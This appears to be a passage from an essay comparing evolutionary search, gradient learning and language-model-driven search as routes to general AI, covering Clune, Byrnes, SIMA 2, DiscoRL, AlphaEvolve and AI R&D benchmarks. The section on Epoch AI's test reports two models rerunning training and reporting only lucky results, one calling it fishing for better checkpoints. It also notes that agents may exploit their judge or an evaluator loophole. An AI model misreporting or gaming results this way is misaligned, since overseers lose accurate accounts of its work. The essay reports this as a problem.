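One commenter replied to Ngo that human evolution had to solve a chicken-and-egg problem. A speaker gains little by putting complex ideas into sounds if nobody can interpret them, and a listener gains little by trying to interpret sounds that carry no complex ideas. Technology poses a similar problem, because the abilities needed to build a technological society may not be much use before one exists. The commenter suspected that this is why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving an AI human language from the start.

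Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* and also apply it to the genetic code. A cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery. Language likewise needs shared symbols and people who can interpret them. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that a population can come close to such a system and then drift away, or settle into a simpler form of communication that works well enough. Honeybees, for instance, dance to tell one another where food is, but they can't combine dances into more complex messages.

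Their argument is a conjecture based on game theory, and they don't measure how likely either transition was. Still, language is a plausible candidate for the one hard step that could have occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated. If it was that step, a search that starts with human language doesn't have to repeat the least likely part of recent human evolution.

Ngo accepted the point about language. The commenter also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned many human-like concepts by predicting text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment matters less than he had thought, but he considered it quite possible that models trained only on text would stop improving before they developed real reasoning.

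Later language models can solve research-level problems in mathematics and carry out long programming projects, which considerably strengthens the commenter's reply. Ngo had also worried that an AI might need thousands or millions of example theories before it could produce new ones. Models have since found new mathematical results, which makes this less of a concern, at least where a computer can check the answer. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't prove that predicting text alone would have been enough. But an AI that learns from human text can evidently acquire broad abilities without fingers, a childhood or a hunting group.

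Language models are much weaker evidence about evolution from scratch. They learn from text written by people who already had general intelligence, and that text contains the results of thousands of years of language, teaching and science. A population in a simulated world without human text would have to develop language by itself, and the success of language models gives little indication of how often it would.

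## Combining evolution with gradient learning and language models

A designer automating the search for general intelligence can replace random mutation with gradient learning or a language model in the parts of the search where each evaluation provides the least information.

The best-known plan for such a search comes from Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a program that starts out simple and learns for itself how to produce general AI. Clune's plan has three "pillars":

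- *Architectures:* a search finds out how to wire the network.
- *Learning algorithms:* a search finds the rule by which the network learns.
- *Environments:* a program generates the worlds and tasks that agents learn from.

None of these requires mutation and selection. Clune treats natural evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence, but adds that it used an unfathomable amount of computation, so researchers need to reproduce whatever made it succeed with less computation. In 2019 hardly anyone had worked on the third pillar, which Clune expected to be the hardest. Clune and colleagues had just published POET as a first step.

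Clune contrasts this with the manual path, in which people invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and later combine them. He lists more than 50 candidate blocks, from attention to planning, and calls the list very partial. Just choosing which of 50 blocks to include gives 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others.

The main evidence for the AI-GA path is that learned systems have replaced hand-designed ones in fields such as computer vision. Vision researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the feature detectors by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let the program learn the features too. The learned systems worked better and on more tasks. Clune expected the same shift in how machine learning systems themselves are designed, and thought the AI-GA path more likely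 to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty. But people still designed the learning algorithm in the vision example, and Steven Byrnes disputes whether a search can replace them there too.

### Byrnes's case for designing the learning algorithm

Byrnes's target in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is narrower than automated search in general. It is a project with three features:

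- An outer algorithm searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people can't tell how the inner one works.
- The inner algorithm is the general intelligence, and it runs without further help from the outer one.

Byrnes thinks a project with two of these features could well succeed, but not one with all three. If people write the learning algorithm and a search only tunes its settings, the second feature is missing. If the system keeps learning by the human-written rule while it works, the third is missing. Byrnes expects something like this last case. He compares the human genome to the source code of a learning program, with engineers doing the job that evolution did.

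Byrnes also argues from history. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines, and as of 2021 people had designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves. This is reasonable evidence about what was practical in 2021, but weaker evidence about the future, because someone could have made the same argument for hand-written feature detectors shortly before learned ones replaced them.

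Byrnes also objects that the third feature makes developers solve the same problem twice. The outer algorithm has to build an understanding of the world during training, and the inner one has to be able to extend that understanding afterwards by a quite different mechanism. Developers who had already got the outer algorithm to build this understanding could leave it running.

Several commenters on the essay reply that this had already begun to happen with GPT-3. After its training by gradient descent, the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, though nobody had designed it to do so. Byrnes answers that this ability isn't the kind of learning general intelligence needs, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and can't keep adding to its knowledge without more training.

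One commenter also thinks machine learning differs from aircraft design because it already relies on enormous automated searches. The commenter argues that the models these searches produce have improved greatly while the search methods have changed little. Byrnes replies that the methods have changed in important ways, and that people invented each change, including the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

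Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a learning algorithm. People have designed nearly all of it if the term means gradient descent and the network it acts on. But the term may also include the ability to learn from a page of instructions, which training produced without anyone knowing how to program it.

### Gradient learning in place of weight mutation

Weight mutation is the easiest part of neuroevolution to replace. Reinforcement learning can train the network instead, while the designer keeps the varied worlds that were meant to make evolution produce general agents.

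DeepMind tried this at scale with its XLand agents in 2021. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them, and each agent in the last round had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. The agents could earn some reward on nearly all of the unfamiliar tasks used to test them. Selection had a minor role. The training system copied the better agents in a small population and varied some of their training settings.

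In 2023 DeepMind's AdA added a longer memory and gave the agent several attempts at each task. After training, the agent's weights stayed fixed, yet it improved from one attempt to the next on unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. Gradient training thus produced lifetime learning, even though a partly developed ability to learn has disadvantages. However, the unfamiliar tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they used the same objects and physics.

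The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, gave an agent much more to start with. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that plays video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind trained it in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Most of the data were recordings of people playing, paired with descriptions or instructions. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

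SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as human players, and both Gemini and game training contributed to its performance. Without game training, Gemini completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and a larger version completed 7.0%. SIMA 1, which learned from human play but didn't use Gemini, succeeded about half as often as SIMA 2.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had never played. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. As a rough comparison, people who knew other video games but not these completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks on their first attempt, and 32% of those in ASKA, a Viking survival game. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, released in 2024, is the better test of generality. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 there by more than ten percentage points.

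This training weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. Its scores fell by 8% on programming, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on hard science questions, relative to the original model. The drop in science is large, though the SIMA Team calls these losses modest.

SIMA 2 can also practise by itself:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that seems achievable.
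2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again. The first model can set more tasks of the kinds that went badly.

This loop has variation and selection, but it uses the selected attempts to train one network by gradient updates, and the network can learn something about every action in each attempt. The agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players.

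The same Gemini model supplied both the rewards and these final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. In a better test, people then gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

The most relevant test for Clune's third pillar used Genie 3, a neural network that generates interactive worlds from a description. After practising in generated city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These tasks mainly involved finding the way to an object, such as a red mushroom, so they required far fewer skills than a full game. Still, Genie 3 can draw on whatever it learned about how real places look and behave, while POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle.

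### Learning the learning rule with gradients

Byrnes claimed in 2021 that searches for learning algorithms only adjusted settings within human designs, and that any exceptions had not produced state-of-the-art results. Researchers were already trying to go further. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as still an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, an agent's estimate of its future reward.

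*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reported that searches with very little built-in structure had so far failed. The researchers instead searched a smaller space, a family of methods that includes PPO, and learned only the component that limits how far each update moves the agent's behaviour. They then studied the learned component and wrote a short formula based on it, which achieved state-of-the-art results on simulated robots. This fits Byrnes's picture well, because people supplied the framework and extracted a simple principle from what the search had found.

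The strongest evidence against Byrnes's claim is DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. In standard reinforcement learning, people write a loss function, a formula that turns an agent's predictions and rewards into an error to reduce. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, takes the place of this formula. The agents also output extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent.

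The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents, each playing its own game, update themselves using the meta-network's current rule. The program then computes how to change the meta-network so that its updates would have left the agents performing better.

That last step uses gradients. Suppose θ is an agent's weights and η the meta-network's. One learning step of size α gives the agent new weights

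θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, η),

where L is the loss that the meta-network defines and ∇ takes its slope with respect to θ. If J is the agent's performance after the step, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′)(dθ′/dη).

The first factor measures how performance depends on the agent's new weights, and the program can estimate it as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The second measures how those weights depend on the rule that produced them, and the program calculates it by working backwards through the learning step.

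A rule with one adjustable number shows how this differs from mutation. Suppose an agent has one weight, which starts at 0 and should be 10, and the rule moves it by a fraction η of the remaining distance. If J is minus the squared distance from 10, then with η at 0.1 the weight becomes 1 and J is −81. The derivative of J with respect to η is 2 × 9 × 10 = 180, which is positive, so η should rise. A mutation search would have to try another value and compare the scores. The difference hardly matters with one number, but a meta-network has a great many, and the calculation gives a derivative for each.

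Oh and colleagues first trained a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two other collections of environments that had not been used to discover it. They trained a second rule on all 103 environments and tested it on further unseen ones, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods. They also worked for agents with more weights and more data than those used in the search, and they improved as the search covered more environments.

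So a learned rule can be state-of-the-art and general enough to help new agents learn tasks it wasn't selected on. This also weakens Byrnes's argument that an outer search receives too few bits to do much design. That argument holds when a whole life yields one score, but gradients through learning provide far more information. Oh and colleagues found that some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, which suggests the rule had discovered useful concepts that nobody built in.

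People still designed a lot of the system, including gradient descent, the agents' networks, the inputs to the meta-network and the training games. The search also needed hundreds of agents running in parallel, and special methods to make the gradients practical to compute. DiscoRL is good evidence that a search can design the central part of a learning algorithm, but it offers little support for blind evolution, because its search depends on gradients that blind evolution doesn't have.

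### Language models in place of random mutation

Some searches can't use gradients because they change program code, where a small edit may change the program's behavior completely or not at all. A language model can propose the edits in these searches. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways to search for learning rules and suggests that many such searches could benefit from a language model.

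Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describe it, a run goes roughly as follows:

1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a simple working program, along with an evaluator that scores any candidate. The system can't modify the evaluator.
2. The system picks one or more good programs from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores and the person's advice.
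3. A language model proposes an edit, which may change many lines at once.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent program to make a child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The system adds the child to the database, ranks the programs by score and diversity, and removes some if the database is full. It then returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps its population varied with techniques such as MAP-Elites and separate subpopulations, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes many uses of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. In one, Nagda and colleagues proved new limits on how closely any efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a form of the travelling salesman problem.

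Such a search can need very few evaluations. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin released in 2025, found a record solution to a circle-packing problem after trying about 150 programs. Each Avida population that evolved EQU went through about 12 million different genomes. The two problems are not comparable in difficulty, but a language model trained on text about logic circuits could probably write EQU on its first attempt.

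The gain is largest in an expressive format, where useful programs are rare. Suppose again that a task needs five particular instructions in order, from a language of 100. A blind search gets all five right once in 10 billion attempts. Suppose a language model gives each correct instruction a probability of one in four when the step is familiar and one in a million when it isn't.

| Source of proposals | Chance of a correct program | Bits that selection has to supply |
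|---|---|---|
| Blind, 100 instructions | 1 in 10 billion | 33 |
| Blind, 1,000 instructions | 1 in a million billion | 50 |
| Model, all steps familiar | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Model, one unfamiliar step | 1 in 256 million | 28 |
| Model, two unfamiliar steps | 1 in 64 trillion | 46 |

When the steps are familiar, the model supplies 23 of the 33 bits, and selection has to supply only ten. Adding 900 useless instructions makes the blind search 100,000 times slower, but it barely slows a search that uses a model that rarely proposes them. The model can also write all five instructions in one edit, so the intermediate programs don't have to be useful. But when a solution needs two steps to which the model assigns very low probability, as in the last row, its proposals are worse than blind ones. Scores and earlier programs in the prompt can reduce this bias, but a search for a new kind of intelligence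 might often need such steps.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary part of these systems contributes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) argues that a model can't write the best algorithm in one attempt, because discovery usually takes many steps guided by feedback. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes the opposing case in its title. If simpler ways of using the same model do about as well, the results come mostly from the model's knowledge and repeated testing, and only slightly from the population.

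AlphaEvolve also depends on a good evaluator. Denying the model access to the evaluator prevents direct tampering, but a program can still exploit a loophole in it. Evolved software for braking aircraft did this by causing a numeric overflow. AlphaEvolve's search also usually produces a program for a single problem, and it neither creates nor improves the language model, which is where the general ability lies.

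### Can language models invent training methods?

A language model could improve itself indirectly, by inventing better ways to train its successors. Agents that did this reliably would complete Clune's second pillar.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for the later stages of language model training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

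Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and part of its gain came from repeated runs that Owen and Bye excluded. After correcting for both, 15% remained, apparently from existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones, a familiar problem in evolutionary search. Both recognised in their notes that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An automated search that accepted such reports would select for luck and misleading write-ups, so the evaluator has to be independent of the agents.

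Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the method. So implementing an idea was an obstacle, as well as coming up with one. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

Broader measurements also show partial success. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports on 45 AI research tasks from about 60 researchers. An agent's score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that it closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 13 models with an average of 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%.

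On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. That figure may understate what the agents achieved. On some tasks, a perfect score requires zero error, which no text predictor can reach because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Without human experts' scores on the same scale, it is hard to know how far the agents are behind them.

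Agents at OpenAI have improved quickly at shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them. Open-ended research is harder, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limitations, though more targeted training might overcome these.

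Small, fast experiments suit the agents better because the agents can test many ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect has agents look for quicker ways to train a language model of 124 million weights to a fixed level of error. They start with a method that takes 3,290 steps. The task is based on a public contest, where the latest claimed record is 2,600 steps, about a fifth fewer. Most of the winning changes alter how each update to the weights is calculated. Short trials like these avoid Byrnes's objection that a learning algorithm takes too long to evaluate, but they can select for methods that help only in small models or early in training.

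If agents take over this work, the result will be a kind of AI-generating algorithm, but it will work more like engineering than evolution. The agents read earlier research, form hypotheses and choose experiments, as Byrnes expected people to do.

### Separating the method from the data

The strongest general AI systems of 2026 came from gradient training on human-produced data. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Both are language models trained this way. No population of agents in a simulated world has produced comparable abilities.

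This is strong evidence about which route is faster with the computing power people have. It is weaker evidence about evolution itself, because the successful systems differ from evolved ones in their data and budgets as well as in the search method. Experiments that change one of these at a time help separate their effects.

| | Human-produced data | Simulated worlds only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning | The strongest general systems of 2026 | XLand and AdA: broad skills within one family of tasks |
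| Evolution | A small model that predicts text, at about 180 times the processor time | Tierra, Polyworld and JaxLife: mostly simple, specialised behaviour |

The right-hand column suggests that gradients alone aren't enough. The XLand and AdA agents had an efficient learning method and an enormous number of tasks, and they became much more adaptable than the agents in Tierra or JaxLife, but nothing in their worlds could have taught them chemistry or law. SIMA 2 was trained in similar ways, but it could follow instructions in several languages and recognise a campfire in an unfamiliar game, largely because it started from Gemini.

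The left-hand column suggests that evolution can also use human data, as it did with a population of a million, but much less efficiently. If evolution were 180 times less efficient at the scale of a leading language model, it would be impractical, and nobody knows whether the gap would stay the same at that scale.

The four cells have received very different amounts of computation, and the lower-right cell has received the least. A run of JaxLife or Tierra uses a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a leading language model, so the failure of such worlds to produce general intelligence is little evidence of what a search with as much computation as a language model would find. The success of gradient training mainly removes a practical reason to run such a search, since anyone with that much computing power can expect more from training on human data.
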